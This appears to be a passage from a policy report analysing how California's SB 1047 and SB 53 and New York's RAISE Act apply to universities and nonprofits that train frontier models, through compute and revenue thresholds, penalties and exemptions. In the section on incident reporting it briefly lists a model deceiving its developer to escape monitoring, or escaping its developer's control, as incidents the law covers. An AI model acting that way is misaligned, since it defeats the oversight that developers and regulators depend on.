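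The largest documented noncommercial training run at the time was TII's Falcon 180B, which used less than 4% of the compute threshold. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed assumed earlier, repeating that run would cost about $5 million, a twentieth of the cost threshold.

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face predicted that academic institutions would soon pass the compute threshold, but that has not happened either. Two years later, Apertus 1.5 had used less than a tenth of 10^26 operations, and the computing for its two main training runs was worth roughly $15 million at the same rental price.

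The prediction also did not account for how the two tests worked together. Cheaper computing would have brought 10^26 operations within reach of more developers, but it would also have lowered the cost of such a run. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million once the rental price falls below about $1.44 an hour per chip, and the bill would then no longer have covered it. A university would have needed $100 million worth of computing for a single model before the bill applied, however fast chips improved.

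Li's concern about a large public investment in AI is harder to dismiss, because such an investment could in principle have paid for a training run of that size. A university in that position might still have been unable to afford compliance, since it can't pay an auditor or a lawyer with supercomputer time. Under the cost test, however, that time counted as money. Compute cost was therefore a flawed measure of wealth, though the flaw would have affected a university only after a grant far larger than any documented noncommercial model had needed.

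The strongest academic objection was that the bill could make companies more cautious about releasing the open-weight models that academics study, even if universities had no duties under it. The cost test does not resolve this concern. Researchers would have kept the open-weight models available in 2024, all of which fell outside the bill, but a company might have withheld a later, larger one.

Bengio accepted that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise". He wanted the public to decide through a democratic process how much risk was acceptable, since nobody can recall an open model after its release. Li gave more weight to the research that open models make possible. Neither side had evidence of how many releases the bill would prevent, and none emerged later because the bill was vetoed.

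### The veto

Newsom (2024) returned the bill unsigned on 29 September. His main objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would have imposed strict standards on a large model even for basic functions. He did not repeat the claim that the bill would burden universities in his veto message.

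Newsom's objection was almost the opposite of Li's and EleutherAI's. They feared that the threshold would catch too many developers, while he complained that it caught too few of the dangerous models. A law built on his objection could have been much worse for universities, since nearly all their models are small and many are specialised. In his veto message, Newsom proposed no other threshold and gave no example of a small model that posed a catastrophic risk. He did insist that California should act before a catastrophe, on the basis of "empirical evidence and science".

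In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for "oversight of massive corporations". Those were the developers he had in mind, but the bill's definitions were never limited to them.

Newsom then convened the working group that wrote the California Report, and Li was among its leaders, according to Wiener's office. The group published its final version in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, sought to implement the group's recommendations and relied mainly on transparency, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The bill still had only a compute threshold when the committee considered it in July 2025. The committee proposed adding a threshold based on the developer's annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

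## California's SB 53: the revenue tier applied to nonprofits and universities

SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, does not exempt nonprofits or universities. A nonprofit or private university that trained a frontier model would have to publish a short report when it released the model, and would have a few other duties. But the law's fines apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A big private university would easily exceed that threshold, while most nonprofits would fall below it. For a few nonprofits, it depends on whether gifts count as revenue, which the law does not specify.

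In November 2026, SB 53 was still the only California law in force that imposed duties on frontier developers, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

### Duties of every frontier developer

The lower tier depends on compute alone. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the enacted text, a frontier developer is a "person" who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. Nonprofit corporations and private universities are persons in the ordinary legal sense. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't define "person", so its effect on public universities is unclear.

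Whenever a frontier developer deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially changed version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report with seven items:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

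None of these items concerns safety testing. A model card, the short description that developers usually publish with a model, is enough if it contains all seven. The teams behind Apertus and Olmo already publish much more.

Releasing a model's weights counts as deployment because the law defines deployment to include letting others modify or copy the model. Sharing a model with another laboratory mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. A university that kept its model for its own researchers would therefore not have to publish a transparency report.

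Frontier developers must also report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Few events qualify as critical safety incidents. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it injures or kills someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener considered this a mistake.

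A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception should protect a researcher who publishes a careful safety evaluation that later turns out to be wrong.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a serious danger or a violation of the law. The term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing this group. The July draft had also protected contractors, board members and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. Their removal matters more to noncommercial developers than to most companies,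 because an organisation that relies on volunteers, as EleutherAI did at first, may have hardly any employees.

### Duties and penalties for large frontier developers

Large frontier developers have all these duties and several heavier ones.

| | Frontier developer below the revenue threshold | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes |
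| No false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and none about compliance with its own framework |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, plus an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Published safety framework | No | Yes |
| Risk assessments summarised at release | No | Yes |
| Reports to the state on risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Civil penalty under the law's own penalty section | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

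The most demanding of these is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer must explain how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risk, how it protects unreleased weights and whether it uses outside evaluators. It must follow the framework, review it every year and publish a reason for any material change within 30 days. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

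The law doesn't prescribe how safe a model must be, but writing a framework and assessing a model against it would still take a small team much more work than the basic transparency report, which might take an afternoon.

The penalties in Section 22757.15 apply only to large frontier developers. The section begins "A large frontier developer that fails to publish" and goes on to list false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. A nonprofit below the revenue threshold that published nothing, or lied about its model's dangers, would violate the law but face no penalty under this section.

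It is hard to tell whether legislators intended this. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 11 September analysis of the bill, explains that the two tiers put stricter duties on "better-resourced" developers while keeping basic duties for everyone. It discusses enforcement only for large developers and does not say how the state would enforce the basic duties. *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, also says that the transparency report and whistleblower rules apply regardless of revenue.

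### Other ways to enforce the basic duties

SB 53's whistleblower section lets an employee of any frontier developer sue over retaliation, seek an injunction and recover attorney's fees if the suit succeeds. Once the employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The law also preserves rights and remedies under other laws.

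This protection extends to employees who report violations of SB 53. A safety researcher at a small nonprofit could tell the attorney general about a missing transparency report without losing their job, although the attorney general could not then fine the nonprofit under section 22757.15. California's Private Attorneys General Act sets a default penalty, usually $100 per affected employee per pay period, for Labor Code violations that have no penalty of their own. This default penalty probably applies to the whistleblower rules, but the total would be tiny for a laboratory with a handful of covered employees.

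California's Unfair Competition Law could reach further because it prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and courts allow plaintiffs to base claims on violations of other statutes, including some that give them no right to sue directly. The attorney general or a district attorney can seek an injunction and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the violation, which would be very difficult to show if, for example, a developer failed to list the languages its model supports.

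A nonprofit could argue that the legislature deliberately limited SB 53's penalties to large developers and that another law should not undo that choice. However, SB 53 states that it does not limit existing remedies. It also has no clause like the one in the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law, that expressly bars private plaintiffs from using the act's provisions to sue under other laws. A stronger argument is that giving away a model is not a "business" practice, particularly if the developer sells nothing.

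Someone injured by a model could also sue for negligence and cite the violation as evidence. They would still have to show that the violation caused the injury, and the seven items in the basic report have little to do with preventing harm. A small nonprofit that ignored its duties would therefore most likely face a court order to comply, perhaps with a modest penalty.

### From $100 million to $500 million

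The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 in July 2025 to spare smaller startups. It took the figure from a transparency proposal by Anthropic, which the bill would regulate.

Under that version, a developer that exceeded the compute threshold but had less than $100 million in revenue would have had no duties. A developer above both thresholds would have had all of them, including a yearly independent audit from 2030. Only the revenue of the "person" that trained the model counted, so a laboratory could have stayed below the revenue threshold by operating through a separate company.

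In early September, Wiener amended the bill again, raising the threshold to $500 million, counting affiliates' revenue toward it, dropping the audits and creating the lower tier. The committee's September analysis says that these and other changes narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but it doesn't explain why the threshold was set at $500 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

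The September changes reduced the duties of some noncommercial developers and added duties for others. A nonprofit with $150 million in revenue had been subject to every duty and now had only the basic ones, while a nonprofit with $50 million, which previously had no duties, also became subject to the basic ones.

The industry disagreed about whether the law should depend on a developer's size. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that the bill now left out dangerous models from organisations with less than $500 million in revenue. They quoted the California Report's warning against generic developer-level thresholds and used its example, DeepSeek. Anthropic supported the bill and thought smaller companies should be exempt because they were less likely to develop powerful models.

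The University of California is also on the committee's list of supporters. A year earlier, researchers at seven of its campuses had signed a statement against SB 1047. The list doesn't include the university's reasons, but SB 53 kept the plan for CalCompute and imposed much lighter duties than SB 1047.

Two findings at the start of the law also help explain the legislature's reasoning. Finding (k) says the law should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Finding (n) states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and might then need new legislation. Neither finding mentions nonprofits. Finding (k) also does not fully explain the revenue threshold, because a nonprofit that had trained a model with twice the required compute might be small but not behind the frontier.

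An earlier draft of SB 53 included a finding, omitted from the enacted law, that 10^26 operations captured "only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". If this were always true, a revenue threshold would add little, but it could be false for a university with free time on a public supercomputer.

### What counts as gross revenues

SB 53 does not define "gross revenues". The term is fairly clear for a company that sells subscriptions, but less clear for an organisation funded by gifts and grants.

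There is a good case for counting gifts toward SB 53's revenue threshold. American accounting standards treat donations to a nonprofit as revenue, even when the donor restricts their use. So does Form 990, the tax return on which most large American charities report their finances. California's Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004 requires charities with "gross revenue" of $2 million or more to have their accounts audited, and it expressly excludes certain government grants from that figure. The exclusion would be unnecessary if gross revenue meant only sales. SB 53 also directs the California Department of Technology, which reviews the definitions each year, to keep the upper tier aimed at "well-resourced" developers, a description that plainly fits a nonprofit with a $600 million gift.

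The case against applying the revenue tier to nonprofits and universities relies mostly on the law's purpose. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes the bill's targets as "the largest AI companies". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the revenue tier in similar terms. The tier's wording also resembles that of the California Consumer Privacy Act, which covers businesses according to their "annual gross revenues" in the preceding calendar year. That act applies only to for-profit organisations, so its revenue test normally concerns commercial income.

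The comparison with the privacy act also supports the opposite conclusion, because the legislature expressly limited that law to for-profit businesses and did not do so in SB 53. A court would probably count gifts and grants as revenue, but a nonprofit near the threshold could not be sure.

Even if gifts count, different records can give different totals:

| Source of money or support | Audited accounts | Form 990 revenue |
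|---|---|---|
| Cash gift | Counted when received | Counted when received |
| Firm promise of money over several years | Mostly counted in the year of the promise | Usually the same, unless the nonprofit uses cash accounting |
| Grant that depends on meeting conditions | Counted as the nonprofit meets them | Usually the same |
| Free use of someone else's computers | Generally counted at market value | Not counted |
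| Rise in the value of investments not yet sold | Counted as a gain | Not counted |

Form 990 also includes a broader figure, "gross receipts". If a charity sells shares for $600 million that it bought for $550 million, its gross receipts rise by $600 million but its revenue rises only by the $50 million gain. SB 53 uses the word "revenues", so the smaller figure seems the better reading. If gross receipts counted, a charity could become a large frontier developer just by moving its savings from one fund to another.

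In each of the four cases below, a developer has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the compute threshold and about 26 times the lower estimate for Apertus 1.5. Such a run would cost about $280 million at the rental price and chip speed assumed earlier, or about $520 million at the pace of the Apertus run, including overheads.

### A nonprofit with $150 million in grants

A nonprofit with $150 million a year in grants and no other large source of income is below the revenue threshold whether or not grants count as revenue. It still has to publish the seven-item report, report incidents, avoid false statements and protect covered employees. It doesn't need a safety framework, and the attorney general can't fine it under section 22757.15.

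This nonprofit could not have paid for the run out of one year's income. It might have saved for several years, or it might have received free computing, which would make it less certain that its revenue was below the threshold. If a cloud company donated the whole run in one year, audited accounts could show $280 million of extra revenue, for a total of $430 million. At the less efficient pace, the donated computing would be worth $520 million and the total would be $670 million, which is above the threshold. The nonprofit would still report $150 million on Form 990, because the form leaves out free use of equipment.

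Donations of this kind already exist on a smaller scale. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million in support for a five-year open-model project led by Ai2, with about half coming from Nvidia. That averages about $30 million a year. Even if Ai2 had to count the full amount as revenue in one year, this support alone would be far below the $500 million threshold.

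### A nonprofit with one gift of $600 million

The lack of a definition of revenue matters most when a nonprofit receives a very large gift. A single gift of $600 million would put the nonprofit over the threshold if gifts count as revenue, but leave it far below if they don't.

Gifts of this size are rare, but in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. The institute doesn't train AI models, and its income in most other years has been a small fraction of that amount.

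Suppose a nonprofit receives $600 million in gifts in 2027 and little else before or after. If gifts count as revenue, it is a large frontier developer throughout 2028, because its revenue in the preceding calendar year exceeded $500 million. It is in the lower tier in 2027 and again in 2029, even if it still has most of the money. It would therefore have to publish a summary of its risk assessments with a new frontier model only if it released the model in 2028.

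The donor can change the result by paying in instalments. Suppose the donor firmly promises six yearly payments of $100 million, with the first due immediately. Audited accounts record the whole promise in the first year but discount the later payments, because money due in the future is worth less. The promise is worth about $533 million at a discount rate of 5%, which is above the $500 million threshold, but just under $500 million at 8%. If the nonprofit has to meet a research target before each payment, it will generally record only $100 million a year and stay below the threshold.

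Counting gifts as revenue would also treat nonprofits more strictly than some startups. If a startup raises $600 million by selling shares, accountants treat the money as capital, not revenue. The startup could have the same model, staff and bank balance as the nonprofit and still remain in the lower tier until its revenue passed the threshold.

### A private university

A private university with billions of dollars in tuition and hospital income meets the revenue test for a large frontier developer. Tuition and patient fees are payments for services, so they count as revenue under any reasonable reading of the law, whether or not gifts and research grants do.

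Stanford, for example, takes in well over $10 billion a year, including revenue from the hospitals it controls. If one of its laboratories trained a frontier model, the university would normally be the "person" responsible, because a laboratory is usually not a separate legal entity. All of the university's revenue would then count toward the threshold, even if the laboratory had only a few million dollars and got its computing time for free.

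The California Report had raised the same problem for large companies from other industries. The compute threshold exempts universities that train only small models. A university that trained a frontier model would need a safety framework, regular reports on internal use and an anonymous reporting channel, and it could face fines of up to $1 million per violation. These would be considerable burdens for one laboratory, but a university of Stanford's size could bear them.

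Hospital revenue is more likely to decide whether a university crosses the threshold when the university has less income of its own. That revenue counts only if the hospital is an affiliate, which the law defines as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. A hospital can call itself affiliated with a university without meeting this test. Harvard's main teaching hospitals, for instance, are separate organisations that Harvard does not control, so their revenue would not count. Harvard's own revenue, about $6.5 billion in its 2024 financial year, would still put it well over the threshold.

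Universities might also set up a separate nonprofit to train the model. If one university controlled it, that university's revenue would still count. If ten universities each appointed one board member and none could direct the others, the nonprofit might have no affiliates, in which case only its own revenue would count. A regulator could argue that the universities had trained the model together and were all frontier developers. That argument would have been easier under SB 1047, which included groups of persons acting together in its definition of "person", but SB 53 has no such wording.

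### A nonprofit that controls a company

The affiliate rule is clearer for a nonprofit that controls a high-revenue company. The OpenAI Foundation is the best-known example. After a restructuring in October 2025, it held about 26% of the shares in OpenAI's operating company and could appoint and remove the company's directors.

SB 53 doesn't define "control". California's Corporations Code generally defines it as the power to direct a corporation's management and policies, directly or indirectly. A right to choose the whole board should meet that definition, even without a majority of the shares. If the foundation itself had trained the model, the company's revenue, about $13 billion in 2025, would be added to the foundation's own, making the foundation a large frontier developer even if it had received no donations.

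OpenAI's operating company trains its models and has enough revenue to count as large by itself, so the affiliate rule matters more for an organisation that does its research in a nonprofit and its sales in a company. Under the July draft, which counted only the developer's own revenue, that arrangement could have kept the nonprofit below the threshold. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* still reports a worry that companies might structure their operations to stay under $500 million. The affiliate rule makes this harder, but companies could still avoid the threshold by splitting into organisations with no common controller.

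Donors can create the same connection. If a donor chooses a nonprofit's board and also controls a company with large sales, the nonprofit and the company are under common control, and the company's revenue counts. A company that gives money to a nonprofit but has no power over its management is not an affiliate, so a nonprofit could run entirely on a large company's donations and remain in the lower tier.

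### Counting only the preceding year

Because only revenue from the preceding calendar year counts, a developer can move between tiers without any change in its model. For example, the Mozilla Foundation, which owns the company that makes Firefox, had consolidated revenue of about $828 million in 2019, a year with a large one-off legal settlement. Its revenue was about $497 million in 2020 and $600 million in 2021. If SB 53 had existed then and Mozilla had trained a frontier model, it would have been in the large-developer tier in 2020, the lower tier in 2021 and the large-developer tier again in 2022.

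Universities' financial years usually end in the summer, so their published accounts do not match the calendar year that the law uses to measure revenue. This makes no difference to Stanford and Harvard, whose revenues are far above $500 million, but a university close to that threshold would have to calculate its calendar-year revenue separately.

The test uses revenue from the preceding year, so a new organisation has none to count, however much money it receives in its first year. A nonprofit founded in January with a gift of $2 billion could train and release a frontier model by December with only the basic duties. The rule also helps some developers plan, because they know on 1 January which tier they are in for the rest of the year. A test based on current revenue could change a developer's duties halfway through a training run.

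*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the decisions California still faces in implementing the law. The timing of coverage is especially important for open-weight developers because they cannot withdraw weights once they have released them. If the new nonprofit released its weights in December, it could become a large frontier developer in January and would then need a framework covering the model.

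## New York's RAISE Act: from a spending test to a revenue test, with a university exemption

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers based on how much they had spent on compute. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 uses a revenue test instead, as California's SB 53 does. The change moved nonprofits with expensive models and little revenue from the full set of duties to a few basic ones. It increased the duties of rich universities outside New York, because the act's exemption for academic research now applies only to universities in the state.

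State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They repealed and replaced the June text. That text was due to take effect 90 days after the first signing, so it was apparently in force for about a week in March.

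### The spending test of June 2025

The June text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), placed all its duties on a "large developer", defined as a person that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A frontier model was one that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, essentially the same test as in SB 1047.

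The total spending requirement added very little, since anyone who had trained one such model had already spent enough to meet it. It mattered only for developers that used distillation, which means training smaller models on the output of larger ones. An earlier State Senate draft also required at least one of the developer's frontier models to have cost more than $5 million. The June text moved that figure to the clause on distilled models, the only place it could make a difference.

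As under SB 1047, developers had to calculate compute cost from market prices for cloud computing. Only the final training run counted, so a nonprofit could have left out its failed runs and smaller experiments. A university with a grant of free supercomputer time could have argued that it had incurred no cost, because the definition began with "the cost incurred to pay for compute". That argument would probably have failed, because market prices would be unnecessary if only a developer's actual spending counted.

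Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and publish a safety and security protocol, put safeguards in place, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways. Deployment included the developer's own use of the model. Developers below the threshold had no duties.

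Legislators had already softened the bill by then. The earlier draft also required a yearly independent audit, protected employees who reported dangers, and made developers write a protocol before starting a training run large enough to bring them under the law.

### What happened when a model changed hands

Under the June text, if a developer transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the recipient became the large developer and took on the duties from then on.

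This could have put a nonprofit under the law even if it had never trained a model or spent anything on compute. For example, if a company had donated an old frontier model, with all rights to it, to a nonprofit that planned to maintain it for researchers, the nonprofit would have become a large developer. If the company had kept a licence to use the model, the company would have remained responsible, because it would have kept some of the rights.

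Publishing a model's weights would not normally have triggered the clause, because a developer that releases a model under an open licence keeps its rights and gives downloaders only permission to use the model. The developer would therefore have kept its duties, and a student who downloaded a copy would not have acquired any.

The clause would also have stopped companies from using the university exemption. If a university trained a model as academic research and then transferred it to a company, the company would have become the large developer. The amended act has no such clause. It covers a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, which a company that acquires a finished model has not done. The state could still argue that the university and the company had acted together from the start, since the act's definition of "person" includes groups acting in concert. That would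 be harder to argue if the university had decided to sell the model only after training it.

### One nonprofit under both versions

The amended text, which the New York State Senate published as bill S. 8828, replaces the spending test with California's two tiers, including the same $500 million revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the safety frameworks and transparency reports in the two states' laws as identical.

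Suppose a nonprofit spends $200 million on compute for one model and has $20 million a year in revenue. At the rental price and chip speed assumed earlier, the money pays for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the model is a frontier model under both versions.

| | June 2025 version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the nonprofit | Large developer | Frontier developer, lower tier |
| Safety document | Full protocol, reviewed every year | None |
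| Report at release | The protocol, with redactions | Seven basic items about the model |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Registration and payments to the state | None | None |
| Maximum penalty under the act | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | None |

A single $10 million fine would have taken half of this nonprofit's yearly revenue. The bill as introduced, according to New York State Senate records, set penalties at up to 5% of the developer's total compute cost for a first violation and up to 15% for later ones. For a developer that had spent $200 million on compute, those maximums would also be $10 million and $30 million.

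The amended act lowers the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only large frontier developers can incur these penalties. The June version also let the attorney general seek a court order against a violation, but the new penalty section lists only monetary penalties. Neither version gives private individuals a right to sue.

The attorney general might still use another law against a nonprofit in the lower tier, because the act preserves existing remedies. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against repeated illegal acts in the conduct of business. As in California, a nonprofit could argue that giving a model away is not business.

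New York gives developers less time than California to report most critical safety incidents. They have 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe one has, while California allows 15 days from discovery. Both states set a 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers. The nonprofit in the example would need someone who could quickly judge whether a report of harm from a downloaded copy met the definition of a critical safety incident.

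The amendment also covers some developers that the June version left out. A developer spending $90 million to train a model with more than 10^26 operations would not have met the June version's spending test, but it has basic duties under the amended act. Those duties begin when training starts, whereas the June version applied only once a developer had trained a frontier model.

### Section 1426 and the university exemption

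New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026) gives the exemption in two short items, and nearly every phrase limits who can use it.

- **"Nothing in this article shall apply"** removes every duty, including incident reports. The June exemption only prevented a university from being a large developer, but since nobody else had duties then, the effect was the same.
- **"accredited colleges and universities"** leaves out independent research institutes. It also seems to leave out a separate company or nonprofit that universities set up to train a model, even if all its researchers are professors.
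- **"in New York state"** is new. The June version exempted accredited colleges and universities without mentioning where they were. A university based elsewhere with a campus in New York could claim the exemption for work done on that campus, but the act does not settle the point.
- **"to the extent"** makes the exemption depend on the activity. The same university could be exempt when it trains a model for a study and covered when it sells access to it.
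- **"academic research regarding artificial intelligence models"** is narrower than the June wording, which was simply "academic research". Training a new model to learn how training works fits easily. A laboratory that trains a general model mainly to analyse medical records is doing research with AI, and a strict reader might say it is not doing research about AI.

The act does not define "academic research". It also leaves some doubt about whether public universities need the exemption, because its definition of "person" refers to nongovernmental organisations.

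Law firms' early summaries of the university exemption can mislead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) contrasts New York, which "explicitly exempts universities for academic research", with California, which has no broad exemption. That contrast was true of the June text, but the two laws are now much alike for a university in any other state.

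The second item in section 1426 exempts the Empire AI consortium and a related institute, both defined in the state's Economic Development Law. Empire AI is a $500 million public-private project that gives researchers in New York access to computing. Its members include Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the Simons Foundation, whose Flatiron Institute does computational science. The exemption is not limited to academic research, so it would cover the consortium even if it trained a model for commercial use. But it names only the consortium and the related institute. If the Flatiron Institute trained a frontier model by itself on Empire AI's computers, it would not obviously be exempt, because it is not an accredited college or university.

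This exemption has little practical effect for now. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) describes the consortium's new $40 million machine as the most powerful academic research computer in the country. If each chip and its share of the other hardware cost $40,000, the machine would have about 1,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, they would take nearly eight years to perform 10^26 operations.

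### Stanford and foreign universities

Under the amended act, location affects both whether a model is covered and whether a university can use the exemption. Section 1425 applies the act to a frontier model only if at least part of its development, deployment or operation takes place in New York. A model that a university trains in California therefore comes under the act if it operates partly in New York, but the university cannot use the exemption.

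If Stanford trained a frontier model and published the weights, people in New York would almost certainly download and run them. The act's wording doesn't require the developer itself to operate the model, so Stanford's case seems weak if it argues that those people were operating their own copies and that it had deployed nothing in the state. A licence that barred users in New York might help Stanford show that it had tried to stay out of the state, but it would not keep copies from getting there. The act would not cover a model that Stanford kept for its own researchers in California.

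Stanford would be a large frontier developer, as it would under California's law, so it would need a safety framework and could face the $1 million and $3 million penalties. It would also have to file a disclosure statement with the new state office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. California's law has no equivalent filing or cost-sharing requirements. The RAISE Act calls the shares "pro rata" but doesn't specify what they are in proportion to, so a university with one model might pay as much as a company with dozens.

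Under the June version, Stanford would have been exempt for the same research. Columbia, which also has revenue of several billion dollars a year, is exempt under both versions.

This difference could make the exemption vulnerable in court. The US Constitution restricts states from favouring their own economic interests over those of other states. The Supreme Court applied this rule to nonprofits in 1997, when it struck down a property-tax exemption in Maine that penalised charities serving mainly people from other states. Stanford could argue that New York's exemption similarly penalises out-of-state universities. New York would then have to show that the distinction served a legitimate purpose that it could not achieve in another way, and it is hard to see why a model from Columbia would be safer than the same model from Stanford. Winning might not help Stanford, though, because a court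 could remove the exemption for everyone.

A foreign university would be in the same legal position. ETH Zurich, one of the two universities behind Apertus, has a yearly budget of roughly 2 billion Swiss francs, mostly from the Swiss government. If training Apertus ever took more than 10^26 operations and people ran the model in New York, ETH would be a frontier developer unless its public status excluded it. Its classification as a large frontier developer would depend on whether government funding counts as revenue. New York would also struggle to collect a fine, because courts in one country generally don't enforce penalties imposed by another.

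### Independent nonprofits

The exemption would not cover Ai2 even if it moved from Seattle to New York, because it is not a college or university. If Ai2 trained a frontier model that was available in New York, it would have only the law's basic duties unless its revenue passed $500 million, when all of the duties would apply.

In a joint project, the exemption would cover only the university's part. If Ai2 and Cornell trained a frontier model together as academic research, Ai2 would still have to publish the basic report and notify the state of any critical safety incident. Ai2 might avoid these duties if Cornell did all the training and Ai2 only supplied data and advice.

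The resulting duties don't match developers' resources or the risks of their models. A small nonprofit has to report incidents, while a New York university with several thousand times its revenue may not have to, even if both release the same kind of model. Universities' ethics boards and other internal oversight could justify treating them differently, but these bodies mostly exist to protect the people and animals in experiments and don't usually review what strangers could do with a published model. The sponsors give no reason in their statements for exempting universities but not research nonprofits.

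### Publishing weights for general use

The hardest case under the RAISE Act is a university that trains a model for research and then publishes it for anyone to use. Its lawyers could argue that publication is part of academic research, because other scientists need the weights to check and extend the results. On that reading, the university has no obligations under the act at any stage.

The phrase "to the extent" supports a different reading, in which training the model is research but distributing it to the general public is a separate activity. The university would then need to publish a transparency report when it released the model. Most private universities large enough to train such a model would also have more than $500 million in revenue, so they would need a safety framework too.

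A court would probably look at what the university did with the model. Posting the weights alongside a paper, under a research licence, would look like scholarship, but running a public chat service, selling access to companies or addressing an announcement to businesses would look much less like it. Apertus involves both kinds of activity, since its developers publish detailed technical reports and Public AI offers the model to ordinary users. A similar release from a New York university could be partly exempt and partly covered.

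A university that wanted to avoid the question could share the weights only with other laboratories, because the act does not treat sharing a model as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. But this would give up much of the benefit of open weights. The danger from a published model doesn't depend on why the university published it, since a criminal can run a copy released with a research paper as easily as one released as a product.

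### The AI Alliance's campaign

The AI Alliance, whose members include technology companies and universities, opposed the bill from the start. AI Alliance (2025) sent a letter to the leaders of both chambers on 10 June 2025, writing as representatives of an open-source community that included "academic experts, and nonprofits". It argued that:

- developers of open models cannot foresee or prevent what other people do with them
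- the bill would be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open-source models in New York
- start-ups would lose access to free models, because companies would stop releasing them or would forbid their use in New York
- the number of operations used in training is an arbitrary measure of risk, since smaller models keep improving.

The letter said that start-ups and their customers would also be harmed. It did not mention the exemption for universities or repeat Fei-Fei Li's argument against SB 1047 that students and researchers would suffer if companies released fewer open models.

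Some of its complaints were overstated. It called the bill's limits on responsibility "untested", but the June text held developers responsible for another person's actions only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable, the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. American courts routinely apply similar ideas in negligence cases. The worry about open models was better founded, since their developers can't monitor users and would have had to satisfy themselves about later uses before release.

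While the bill was waiting for Hochul's signature, the Alliance targeted it again with advertisements titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth", which ran from 23 November (Field, 2025, *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, The Verge). Field estimated from Meta's records that the campaign cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people.

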